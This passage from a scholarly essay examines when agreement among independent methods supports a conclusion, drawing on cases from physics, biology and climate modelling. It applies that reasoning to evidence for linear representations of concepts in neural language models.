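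On Weisberg's account, even the theorem gets its confirmation from the evidence that justifies using this type of equation to model populations. Harris finds that notion of confirmation unclear. Still, it seems right to separate the link from the core, and doing so concedes much of what Orzack and Sober wanted.

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni made a bolder claim in 2010. They argued that if different simplifications cause unrelated errors, agreement among models should raise our confidence that the result depends on the core in the world and not only in the models. Harris disputed this in 2021, arguing that models with a common core can't give independent results. Learning that one of them produces the Volterra effect is a good reason to expect it from the next, even for someone who already knows that the effect occurs in nature. Someone who knows that the Volterra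 principle itself is true learns less about the second model from the first, but most models share further simplifications, which again make their results dependent on one another.

The criticism defeats the argument as Kuorikoski and his colleagues stated it. Agreement among models can still add some support when the models are partly dependent. The larger gap is that nobody has given a general reason why models with false assumptions should tend to agree on true results.

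In *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, Lehtinen (2015) defends robustness without relying on independence. Scientists can check some of a climate model's results, such as past temperatures, but can't yet check others, such as future temperatures. Matching past temperatures supports the forecast only if both results depend on the same assumptions, and in a model with many assumptions nobody knows at first whether they do. Modellers can find out by replacing assumptions. If both results survive after they have replaced every assumption except the heating effect of greenhouse gases, that assumption is probably responsible for both, and the temperature record supports the forecast more strongly than before. If the result for past temperatures depends on two assumptions and the forecast on three others, the record doesn't support the forecast.

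The same procedure can help locate the source of a failure. The models in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change underestimated how fast the Arctic's summer sea ice melts, which was some evidence against all their assumptions, including the greenhouse assumption. About a quarter of the models in the panel's next report got the rate right. If a model can do that and keep the greenhouse assumption, the earlier failure probably had another cause. Lehtinen accepts the critics' point that agreement among models that forecast the same warming confirms nothing by itself. Confirmation comes from the data, and comparing models only shows which results the data bear on. By the same reasoning, a small artificial network can support a claim about a large language model if the small network's core assumptions also predict something that researchers can check in the large model.

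### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues that agreeing methods need not be independent, and uses the discovery of Brownian motion to show why. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jostling in water. He suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion, until he saw grains of many shapes from other plants do the same. He then considered a cause peculiar to living matter, until he saw powdered minerals move too. These experiments had the same water and lighting and much the same procedure, so a fault in one would very likely have been a fault in the others. But each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the light, and by the early twentieth century the best remaining explanation was that invisible molecules were knocking the particles around.

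On this account, a new method adds support for a hypothesis when the hypothesis leads us to expect the same result as before, and some rival that also explained the old results leads us to expect a different one. The amount of support depends on how probable the rival was before the new result. Suppose the molecular explanation starts with a probability of 30%, a vital force with 50%, and all other explanations together with 20%. The discovery that mineral dust also moves rules out the vital force. If all the remaining explanations predicted that motion equally well, the probability of the molecular explanation rises to 60%.

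The account explains why a small change to an experiment can be more informative than a large one. For the same reason, outside film reviews were a better test of Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction than a sixth algorithm would have been. But the remaining 40% in the example includes explanations that nobody has thought of, and scientists can't design an experiment to rule those out. Even after many eliminations, the true explanation may be one they never considered.

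Schupbach extends the same reasoning to theoretical models, but Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that it often doesn't apply to them. The dispute concerns an example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg. A climate simulation implies that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. One rival explanation is that this result comes from how the simulation approximates clouds, which are too small for its grid. To test this, the modellers use a different approximation. If the result is still above 2 °C, Winsberg considers the rival explanation much less likely.

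Harris replies that the warming of the real planet can't by itself explain what a computer program prints. The full explanation must be that the planet would warm by more than 2 °C and that both simulations are fit to detect this, not merely lucky. But the two simulations treat clouds in contradictory ways. If the difference matters to the result, at most one simulation can be fit, and the explanation is false. If it doesn't matter, the two were bound to agree, so there is no rival explanation for the second run to rule out.

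Most modellers don't know which of these situations they are in. Harris holds that the account fails for them too, because they are only unsure which way it fails, but this seems too quick. Someone who is unsure gives some probability to "both simulations are fit" and some to "the output came from the first treatment of clouds", and the second run helps distinguish between those. It can't distinguish two fit simulations from two that are unfit in the same way, because we would expect agreement in either case. The second run therefore mainly supports the claim that the treatment of clouds doesn't drive the output, and its support for the warming itself is weaker and less direct.

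Harris suggests a different reason to value agreement among models that contradict each other. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not who. If everybody in the room names the same suspect, without collusion, the detective should believe them, because the witness must be among those who named that suspect. Similarly, a larger and more varied set of climate models is more likely to include an adequate one. The argument works only if there is a witness in the room, which corresponds to Orzack and Sober's condition that a true model, or at least an adequate one, must be on the list. Harris similarly worries that, in a later version of Lehtinen's proposal, the strength of the support depends on how well modellers have sampled the assumptions they could have made, which they seldom know.

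### Guarding against false assumptions

A second method can also protect against mistaken assumptions in the first. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence, which is how clearly it points to a hypothesis, from its security, which is how well the claim to have evidence would hold up if one of its assumptions were false. Scientists can use a second method to check the first method's assumptions, or keep it as a backup in case those assumptions fail.

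Staley's example is the search for the top quark, an elementary particle for which a team at Fermilab announced evidence in 1994. One part of the search looked for particle collisions that had produced a bottom quark, a sign that a top quark had decayed. The main algorithm picked out 6 such collisions, but processes other than top quark decay should have produced only about 2.3. Two other algorithms, which analysed data from the same detector with partly different assumptions, between them picked out 5 of the same 6. The team had already found that when the main algorithm wrongly reported a bottom quark, another algorithm repeated the mistake only about 20% of the time. If all 6 had been mistakes, the other algorithms should have picked out about one of them.

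The agreement was informative because it was compared with false alarms. Staley borrows a term from psychology, discriminant validation, for the requirement that methods that agree when something is present must not also agree when it is absent. A particle detector that gives a signal half the time when no particle is there will often confirm another detector by accident. Staley treats such confirmation as worthless. That is slightly too strong, but the confirmation is weak, with a likelihood ratio of at most 2. Discriminant validation also catches shared faults, such as radiation that gets through the shielding around both detectors. In interpretability, null controls serve the same purpose.

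The Fermilab team also pooled three separate searches and calculated that background processes alone would produce that many candidates with a probability of only 0.0026. That figure is right only if the assumptions behind all three searches are right. If those behind one search are wrong, the team probably still has some evidence, but less than it reported. Staley concludes that scientists have to choose between pooling results to make a stronger claim and holding one result back to protect the claim they make from another.

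### When methods disagree, and whether agreement matters

In the cases so far, the methods all agreed. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) argues that methods usually disagree in practice, and that robustness then gives no guidance. Its example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians believed it spread by contact, because they rarely caught it from patients without close care and saw outbreaks stay local. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could spread through the air. They pointed to mathematical models, an outbreak on a grounded aircraft, and experiments in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters. Animal studies gave mixed results. Using more methods had produced more disagreement, and there was no accepted way to weigh evidence like the aircraft outbreak against clinicians' experience.

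Two methods may also measure slightly different things, and then scientists need extra assumptions even to say whether the results conflict. Interpretability has this problem when probing and steering yield different directions for the same concept. Stegenga acknowledges that one case can't show that disagreement is the norm, but the point about guidance holds however common disagreement is.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, goes further and denies that reaching one result by diverse methods has any special value. Hudson first argues that the usual probability calculations would make it unnecessary to design different experiments. If methods only have to be independent given that the claim is true, then repeating one experiment with trivial changes would push confidence up to its limit. This is a good objection to careless calculations, but it doesn't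 apply to those that allow for a lasting fault in the source, such as Claveau and Grenier's, in which an exact repeat adds nothing.

A second argument is that people can agree on a falsehood for different reasons. In the sixteenth century, one person might have believed that the sun circled the Earth because the Church taught it, another because Copernicus seemed unconvincing, and a third because of Ptolemy's astronomy. Similarly, ten witnesses who report the same six characters on a taxi's number plate can't all have guessed them, but the driver may have fitted a trick plate. In Hudson's view, the quality of the procedure that produced a result is what assures scientists of it, and if they have a very reliable procedure, they gain little by adding a less reliable one for the same claim. Diverse methods are better used to find out different things about an object and see whether they fit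 together. For example, Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter did more to discredit an Earth-centred universe than any count of opinions could have.

The trick plate example supports variety more than Hudson allows, because a look at the engine number might expose the trick when an eleventh witness wouldn't. The best way for scientists to learn that a procedure is good is calibration, which means checking it on cases where they already know the answer. A well-calibrated method does deserve more trust than several untested ones that agree. But Hudson's advice is harder to follow where known answers are scarce, as they are for the contents of language models, because researchers then have to judge their methods partly by comparing them with one another.

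### Two agreements that held up

Nearly everyone in this debate discusses the French physicist Jean Perrin. Scientists had long argued over whether molecules were real or only a convenient fiction. In 1913 Perrin listed thirteen ways to obtain Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The methods drew on phenomena as different as the viscosity of gases, Brownian motion, the blue of the sky, the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay. The results ranged from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.022 × 10²³.

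The agreement among Perrin's procedures for estimating Avogadro's number is impressive because they could easily have disagreed. A mistaken theory of molecules might have put any of the estimates off by a factor of a thousand, and it is hard to imagine one error that would make the estimates from gas viscosity and radioactivity match. Two interpretability groups that both report "a direction" for a concept have agreed on far less, because agreement on a yes-or-no question is much easier to reach by mistake.

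Philosophers still dispute how Perrin's argument worked. Castellani's *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* collects the main readings. Wesley Salmon took the existence of molecules to be the common cause of all the results. Hudson instead reads the case as one of calibration, in which the argument depends on how far scientists could trust particular procedures. The results partly support both readings. The match is very hard to explain without molecules, but most of the thirteen values were too high, some by more than 10%. The agreement was therefore much better evidence for the existence of molecules than for their number, and physicists needed better individual methods to get an accurate count.

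The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration deliberately tested for agreement when it made the first image of a black hole, published in 2019. It had linked radio telescopes across the world to observe the centre of the galaxy M87, but they covered so little of the Earth's surface that many different images would have fitted the data. Four teams therefore made images without communicating with each other. Two used an established technique that builds an image out of bright points, and two used newer techniques that search for a plausible image consistent with the data. All four got a ring that was brighter on its southern side.

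The four teams had the same observations, so their agreement could not reveal a fault in the telescopes. The agreement could also have come from a shared expectation, since theorists had predicted a ring. The collaboration partly addressed this worry by making artificial data from several known shapes, including a filled disc and a pair of blobs, and testing three software packages on them. It kept the settings that recovered the right shapes, so software that turned everything into a ring would have failed. The test served as both calibration and discriminant validation, and it probably did more for the image's credibility than the number of teams did.

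Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues argued in 2022 that the ring was an artefact of the gaps between telescopes, but other groups outside the collaboration recovered it from the same data. Observations from 2018, with an extra telescope in Greenland, again showed a ring of the same size. These observations addressed the possibility that something had gone wrong in the original observing, which no reanalysis of the original data could have excluded.

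### The mesosome

Agreement was less reliable in the case of the mesosome, a bag-shaped fold of membrane that bacteriologists began to see in bacteria under electron microscopes in the 1950s. Many laboratories found it, in many species, and researchers proposed functions for it in cell division and respiration. To survive in the microscope, the cells needed harsh preparation, usually with chemicals that fixed their contents in place. When researchers froze bacteria very quickly without chemical fixation, the mesosomes mostly disappeared. By the 1980s most bacteriologists had concluded that the preparation created them.

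Philosophers have drawn opposite lessons from the mesosome case. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that several preparation methods had shown mesosomes, so anyone who trusted robust results would have believed in them. Stegenga also uses the case to show that agreement between methods can support a wrong conclusion. Sylvia Culp replied to Rasmussen in 1994 that robustness exposed the error. Schupbach summarises her argument as being that mesosomes appeared with some preparation methods and not others, so they were never robust across the full range of methods. Hudson also disagreed with Culp in 1999, arguing that microbiologists had judged which preparations were reliable rather than counting agreements.

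Part of the disagreement is about dates. While most preparations involved chemical fixation, agreement between them couldn't rule out that fixation had produced the mesosomes. Rapid freezing was valuable because it could confirm or rule out that explanation, as one would expect from Schupbach's account. But when frozen cells showed no mesosomes, the methods conflicted, and a rule that favours agreement could not have settled which method to trust. Researchers needed a reason to think that freezing disturbed cells less than the chemicals did, and Hudson seems right about that step.

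The case is uncomfortable for interpretability because the early microscopists did vary their methods. They changed the details of the preparation and the species of bacterium, and agreement across those changes would have been good evidence against many possible faults. But the actual fault was in a step that most of them shared and that nobody could leave out until a new technique arrived. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders also differ in many details, but they can all return only directions.

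### Shared code and shared expectations

Climate scientists have tried to measure how much their models share. Modelling centres often borrow parts of each other's programs, and a new model may begin as a copy of an old one. In 2023, Peter Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 models, mostly from published descriptions of their atmospheric components, and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often gave similar results. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated the effective number of models from their errors in reproducing the recent climate, and concluded that a set of 24 was equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. Even weak dependence can cause a loss this large. In the usual formula for equally correlated sources, a correlation of only 0.09 between errors reduces 24 sources to the equivalent of about 8.

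Shared code is a useful warning that models may share errors, but it doesn't guarantee that they do. Harris points out that two models may be mostly alike yet treat clouds differently, where the uncertainty is greatest, while two that look very different may differ only in ways that hardly matter. Counting families of related models would misjudge both pairs. Climate scientists can compare their models with decades of weather records to see which errors recur. Interpretability researchers can trace how their models, data sets and autoencoders are related, but they have much less to check their findings against.

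Researchers can also make results agree when their instruments have nothing in common. In 1926 the physicist Albert Michelson measured the speed of light as 299,796 kilometres per second, within 4 kilometres per second of today's value of 299,792. Over the next fifteen years several groups, some using rotating mirrors and some using electrical shutters, published values near 299,775. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed the measurements and recommended 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. His value was too low by about four times that uncertainty. After the Second World War, measurements with microwaves and radar brought the figure back up.

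A common explanation is that physicists search hard for mistakes when a result differs from the accepted value, and stop searching when it matches. Richard Feynman gave this explanation for measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan had published a value that was slightly too low, and Feynman said later experimenters moved away from it only in small steps because they were more suspicious of high results than low ones. Neither case proves the explanation, since the different kinds of apparatus may have had unnoticed faults in the same direction. But this bias can occur without dishonesty, and changing instruments doesn't prevent it. To guard against it, physicists now often hide the final value from themselves until they have settled on the analysis. Interpretability researchers who expect to find a direction, and who keep adjusting a method until it finds one, can produce agreement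 in the same way.

### What a choice of famous cases leaves out

These cases don't show how often agreement leads to a correct conclusion. Philosophers discuss Perrin and the mesosome because each illustrates a point well, and a different choice of cases would make agreement look more or less reliable. Stegenga observes that historians of science write more about its achievements, where agreement is easy to see afterwards, than about the long periods when results conflicted. Historians also write about spectacular errors, but rarely about agreements that turned out slightly wrong or that nobody ever checked.

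Hindsight also affects how we describe each case. We can easily call the early preparations of bacteria too similar now that we know chemical fixation was the problem. If mesosomes had been real, textbooks might have cited the same preparations as an example of independent methods. To estimate how often agreement is right, someone would have to list the claims that several methods supported at a given date, judge how independent the methods were without knowing the outcomes, and then check which claims held up.

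Physical constants come closest to such a list, because physicists have published recommended values for them every few years, each with a stated uncertainty. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared older values with later ones and found that the stated uncertainties had often been much too small. Their evidence covers a whole series of judgements, but only in one field, which has better instruments and clearer questions than most. Interpretability is too young to have a comparable record.

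## Linear representation: what separate fields found and whether it is one claim

Researchers have reported linear structure in neural networks for more than ten years. Interpretability has no long record of settled claims, but these reports go back far enough to trace who found linear structure, why they were looking and what they took from each other. There were far fewer independent lines of research than reports, and the reports do not all make the same claim.

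### Who found linear structure and what they borrowed

The best-known early finding came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig examined the embeddings in a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time and had been trained to predict the next word. The difference between the embeddings for "man" and "woman" was nearly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". They could therefore answer "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and finding the word nearest to the result. This method correctly answered almost 40% of their grammar questions. Nobody had trained the network to make these differences match, and they might easily have been unrelated.

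Other researchers soon built on the discovery. GloVe, a set of embeddings from 2014, doesn't count as a second discovery, because its designers chose the training objective partly so that differences between words would carry meaning. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove prejudice from embeddings that completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They found a gender direction from ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and subtracted it from words that should be neutral. This cut the share of the embedding's analogies that human judges called stereotyped from 19% to 6%. In 2019, however, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg trained a non-linear classifier on the corrected embeddings and could still tell with about 89% accuracy whether a word had originally leaned male or female, so the gender direction, though real and useful, didn't hold all the information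 about gender.

Work on image networks began separately. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes to measure how well each layer separates image classes. A linear classifier was a natural choice because the last layer of such a network is itself one. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues used the same idea to explain a network's decisions to its users. They trained a probe to distinguish the network's activations on, for example, striped pictures from its activations on other pictures. They called the probe's direction a "concept vector" and measured whether a small push along it raised the network's score for "zebra". Researchers working on image generation instead borrowed vector arithmetic from word embeddings. In 2015 Alec Radford and colleagues generated pictures of a smiling man by starting with the vector for a smiling woman, subtracting the one for a neutral woman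 and adding the one for a neutral man.

Neuroscientists had used linear readers much earlier. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues predicted the direction of a monkey's arm movement by giving each recorded neuron an arrow for its preferred direction and adding up the arrows, weighted by the neurons' activity. In 2005 Chou Hung and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings from monkeys' visual cortex and identified objects from the activity of about 100 neurons. Linear readers are biologically plausible because a neuron further along can roughly compute a weighted sum of its inputs. These studies did not draw on word embeddings, but they are evidence about brains rather than artificial networks.

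Identifiability theory is the branch of statistics concerned with whether data can determine a model's internal variables or whether several versions would fit equally well. In 2021 Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved that, for a large family of networks and under certain conditions, two networks with the same outputs have representations that differ only by a linear transformation. *All or None* (2024) studies identifiability for the linear properties of language models. Linear transformations keep parallel arrows parallel, so if one of two such networks has parallel arrows from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman", the other must have them too. This could help explain why groups with different models find the same linear structure, but not why any model has it.

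AI safety researchers, the last to take up the subject, wanted to control language models without retraining them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering as an extension of word-embedding arithmetic to a model's inner layers. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, took the linear hypothesis as a premise. They reasoned that if two models build their activations from the same directions, a linear map plus a constant should translate one model's activations into the other's. They fitted such a map from Gemma-2B to the larger Gemma-9B, and steering vectors translated with it still worked. This result gives the premise some support, though the two models come from one family and probably learned from similar text.

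The idea of linear representation arose separately in three lines of empirical work, on word embeddings, brain recordings and probes of image networks, and once in mathematics. Work on bias removal, image arithmetic and steering took the idea from earlier research. Only the embedding researchers found linear structure without first choosing a linear decoder. A linear decoder can fail, but any success it has will look linear.

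### How the test and the feature change the result

Even the original discovery depended heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe scored 75% on an older set of analogies but under 30% on a larger one called BATS. The choice of relations probably accounts for part of the gap. More than half of the older set's questions about meaning concerned capital cities, whereas BATS covers forty relations evenly. The usual scoring was also generous because, as Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016, it rules out the three words in the question as answers. Without that rule, the word nearest to king − man + woman is often "king".

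Jack Merullo and colleagues found a condition in 2025 that may explain why capitals do so well. In two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, they looked for a linear map from a model's activations for a subject to its activations for a related object:

h(object) = W·h(subject) + b,

where one table of weights W and one offset b must serve for every pair in the relation. Such maps tended to exist when the two names often appeared together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. They tended not to exist for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models could learn both relations well, so knowing the facts wasn't enough. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether frequency causes linearity or merely goes with it. Either way, researchers who test familiar examples may find more linear structure than they would elsewhere.

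How researchers define a feature can matter as much as the data. Othello-GPT is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on game records to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. In 2022 they reported that non-linear probes could recover the board from the model's activations but linear probes did poorly. Neel Nanda and colleagues revisited the model in 2023. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for black versus white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but when Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes in a middle layer reached 99%.

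The reason is that the players take turns. If the activation along some direction is +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, then black discs give +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns. Neither sign fits all the examples a linear probe for "black" is trained on. To recover the colour, the probe would have to multiply this activation by another that records whose turn it is, but it computes only a weighted sum, which can't multiply two activations.

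Redefining a feature after a probe fails gives a hypothesis extra chances to succeed. Suppose a linear probe works 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true of the network and 20% of the time if it is false. One success has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If researchers may try five definitions of the feature and report whichever works, and the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 67% of the time even if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5.

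The Othello-GPT result is stronger evidence than this calculation suggests. "Mine" and "yours" are natural categories for a network that has to list the moves open to whoever plays next, and 99% accuracy is unlikely to be luck. Nanda and colleagues also pushed the activations along the new direction to flip a disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, which relabelling alone couldn't have guaranteed. But nobody had a rule in advance for deciding which labels the hypothesis covered, so the failure with black and white didn't count against it.

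Stating each claim for a named model, location, feature and data, as Lee and colleagues recommend, would remove this freedom. Suppose researchers decide in advance to accept up to 5% error on Othello positions. "Mine" then passes in the middle layer, with 1% error, and "black" fails, with 25–38%. Both results stand because they concern different features. The two GloVe scores likewise belong to separate claims about different data. But each claim becomes very narrow. Even a hundred confirmed claims of this kind would not establish a general law unless someone could also predict which models, layers and features it holds for, which nobody can do yet.

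### Theories of the last layer

Two related theories offer a reason to expect directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, begin with how a language model chooses a word. At its last layer, the model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far, x, and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word, y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", then

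log odds of "queen" = λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)].

If the arrow in brackets points the same way for every pair of words that differ only in gender, a single direction measures gender for all of them.

Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". Word pairs that differ in a concept may be separated by parallel vectors, a linear probe may measure the concept, or a steering vector may change the concept without changing others. They prove how these are related. Suppose changing a word's gender shifts its vector by (1, 0), and changing it from English to French shifts its vector by (1, 1). A good steering vector for gender must have a positive dot product with (1, 0), to make "queen" more likely, and a zero dot product with (1, 1), to keep the language unchanged. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions, but it lies at 45 degrees to (1, 0), the direction that measures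 gender.

Park and colleagues bring the two together by changing which vectors count as perpendicular. Their causal inner product is a rule for multiplying vectors under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) gives such a rule, and multiplying (1, 0) by it produces the steering vector (1, −1). They can choose the rule because training does not fix the ordinary angles. Stretching or skewing all the word vectors leaves every probability the same if the text vectors are adjusted to compensate. Such a change can alter the angles between vectors, although parallel vectors stay parallel.

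In the Llama 2 model, Park and colleagues found parallel arrows for gender, translation, plurals and several other concepts, though not for the relation between a thing and its parts. They also found that unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product. This second finding is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 2's smaller version, typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the same near-right angles practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Their criticism also applies to a later extension by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 900 concepts such as "animal" that have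 no natural opposite. The criticism weakens the finding of parallel arrows much less, because random arrows wouldn't be parallel.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why training would produce such arrows. In their simplified picture of language, each word is a list of yes-or-no concepts, and the text so far settles some of them. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", royalty is settled and gender is open. If the odds of female over male don't depend on the other concepts, an accurate model must give every gender arrow the same product with every text vector that leaves gender open. The gender arrows then can't differ in any direction those text vectors cover, so they are parallel within those directions.

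Real concepts are rarely so independent, but Jiang and colleagues add a second argument that doesn't need them to be. When the text settles gender, words of the other gender should have a probability of zero. The model can only approach zero by making the products larger, so training keeps lengthening the gender arrows. As they grow, they turn towards the direction that best separates "female" texts from "male" ones, which is the same for every pair. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the arrows for one concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In Llama 2, arrows between French and Spanish sentences lined up better with matching word pairs than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

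These two theories aren't independent confirmations. They share an author, Victor Veitch, and their experiments use Llama 2 and the same 27 sets of word pairs, mostly from BATS. Both also treat concepts as yes-or-no. Any two values can be joined by a straight line, so a theory of this kind can't predict how a model will arrange the seven days of the week or a range of dates.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for the cause of linear representation in the design of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Many parts of a transformer pass information on through linear maps, and they prove that any feature such a map can decode must lie in a fixed subspace. The theorem covers only linearly decodable features, so it assumes much of what needs explaining. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers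 modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a non-linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and in those runs the probe succeeded.

So a network can solve a problem without making the answer linearly readable, and the form of the output layer may affect whether the answer is linearly readable. Jiang and colleagues argue that linear structure doesn't depend on architecture, but their equations include the output step that Saurez and colleagues removed, so the two explanations overlap more than they first appear to.

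### Theory at the end, evidence in the middle

The theorems of Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues hold only for the layer just before the output, because it is the only layer whose products with word vectors give the probabilities. In the experiments surveyed by Lee and colleagues, linear structure is clearest in earlier layers. Probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through. In one model with 28 layers, probing and steering for traits such as refusal and flattery worked best at layer 15. Most of the non-linear representations in the survey came from the last layer. We would expect the opposite pattern if the last-layer theory explained the experiments.

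The theorems and most probing studies differ in the concepts they cover as well as the layers. The theorems are about properties of the next word, such as whether it will be "king" or "queen", while most probing studies are about properties of the text so far, such as whether a review is favourable. A model might compute by its middle layers that a review is favourable, then discard that information once it has determined the next word, which may simply be "the". This would explain the pattern, although Lee and colleagues treat the reason as unknown.

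Theory and experiment are therefore compatible, but they support different claims. A researcher who cites the theorems to justify a probe at layer 15 is using a proof about one set of vectors to interpret measurements of another. The argument from architecture extends to the middle layers, because attention heads there also pass on information through linear maps. But other components in those layers combine many weighted sums non-linearly, so they could use a curved arrangement too.

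### Circles, spirals and sizes

The best-studied exception to the strong form, on which every feature is a direction, is how language models represent the days of the week and the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same with the months. Although each dictionary entry is a single direction, a group of entries can trace a curve, so researchers who look for non-linear structure can sometimes find it with a linear tool.

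They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues replaced a model's position on the circle with the position of another day and set the rest of that activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but couldn't use them for this task, and it correctly answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months, roughly as many as it would by guessing.

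Whether the circle counts as non-linear depends on the definition. If the seven days sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1 and each is measured along the direction of Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and every other day scores below zero. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 finds Monday perfectly, and similar probes find the other days. A circle can therefore satisfy the definition of formation that Lee and colleagues propose, even though they list it as a counterexample. But no single vector moves every day to the next, because the vector from Thursday to Friday points almost the opposite way from the vector from Monday to Tuesday. A laboratory that only probed for individual days would report a linear representation, while one that tried to steer from each day to the next with one vector would report a failure.

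Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three language models represent numbers on a spiral when adding. Position along the spiral's axis follows the number's size, while the angle repeats and can encode features such as the last digit. Engels and colleagues accept that circles and spirals are linear in the wider sense that they fit inside a space of a few dimensions. They object only to the assumption that every feature has a single dimension.

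In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol at a different magnitude instead of in a different direction. Because the symbols share the same directions, no choice of subspaces separates them. Decimal numbers are similar, in that finding the middle digit of 352 requires first recognising the 3 and subtracting 300, which no weighted sum can do. The result refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, though nobody has shown that large language models rely on such a code.

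### Curves, and what counts as the same representation

Recent work on dates shows that one set of activations can support both a linear and a non-linear description. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe could predict the release year of songs, films and books from Llama 2's activations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used the same model and data, with 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method instead searches for the smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can predict best, and finds the direction for each. It found several, some of which a linear probe could recover more accurately than the year itself. Together, the functions describe a curve that bends through several dimensions and roughly separates the decades.

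A simple curve shows why the two studies don't conflict. If a network stores a quantity z as the point (z, z²), a linear probe can read z exactly from the first number, but steering in a straight line can fail. Adding (1, 1) moves the point for 0 to the point for 1, but adding it again gives (2, 2), whereas the network represents 2 as (2, 4). When Modell steered Llama 2 along the curve instead of along a straight line, the model's answers about release years moved towards the chosen year, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

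Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that "linear representation" names a family of claims, which can be told apart only by specifying which changes to the activations would leave the representation the same. For example, if we double the first number in every activation and halve the weight that the next layer puts on it, the network computes the same outputs. If the arrow from unfavourable to favourable reviews was (1, 1), it is now (2, 1). A probe that had the weights (1, 1) now needs (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The arrow and the probe were parallel before the change, and now their cosine is 0.8, although the network's behaviour is the same.

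The arrow and the probe are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists with the same number of entries. Yao and colleagues conclude that a probing result and a steering result can both be correct without supporting each other, unless someone has justified a way of comparing them. The same care is needed within a single study. They discuss work on refusal that adds a vector to the activations and also removes the activations' component along that vector's direction. The vector's length affects only the first intervention. Both interventions worked, but "refusal is a single direction" combines two different claims.

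Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, even if another network with the same behaviour would have different ones. But they add that researchers would then have to show that the angles stay stable when they train the network again, which they rarely do. The argument matters most inside attention heads, where the design allows almost any rescaling that changes angles but not behaviour. The design allows much less rescaling in the main stream of activations between layers, so cosines there are more reliable. The argument doesn't justify dismissing the many comparisons of directions in that stream, but a high cosine is evidence about a network's coordinates as well as its concepts.

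### Which form the agreement supports

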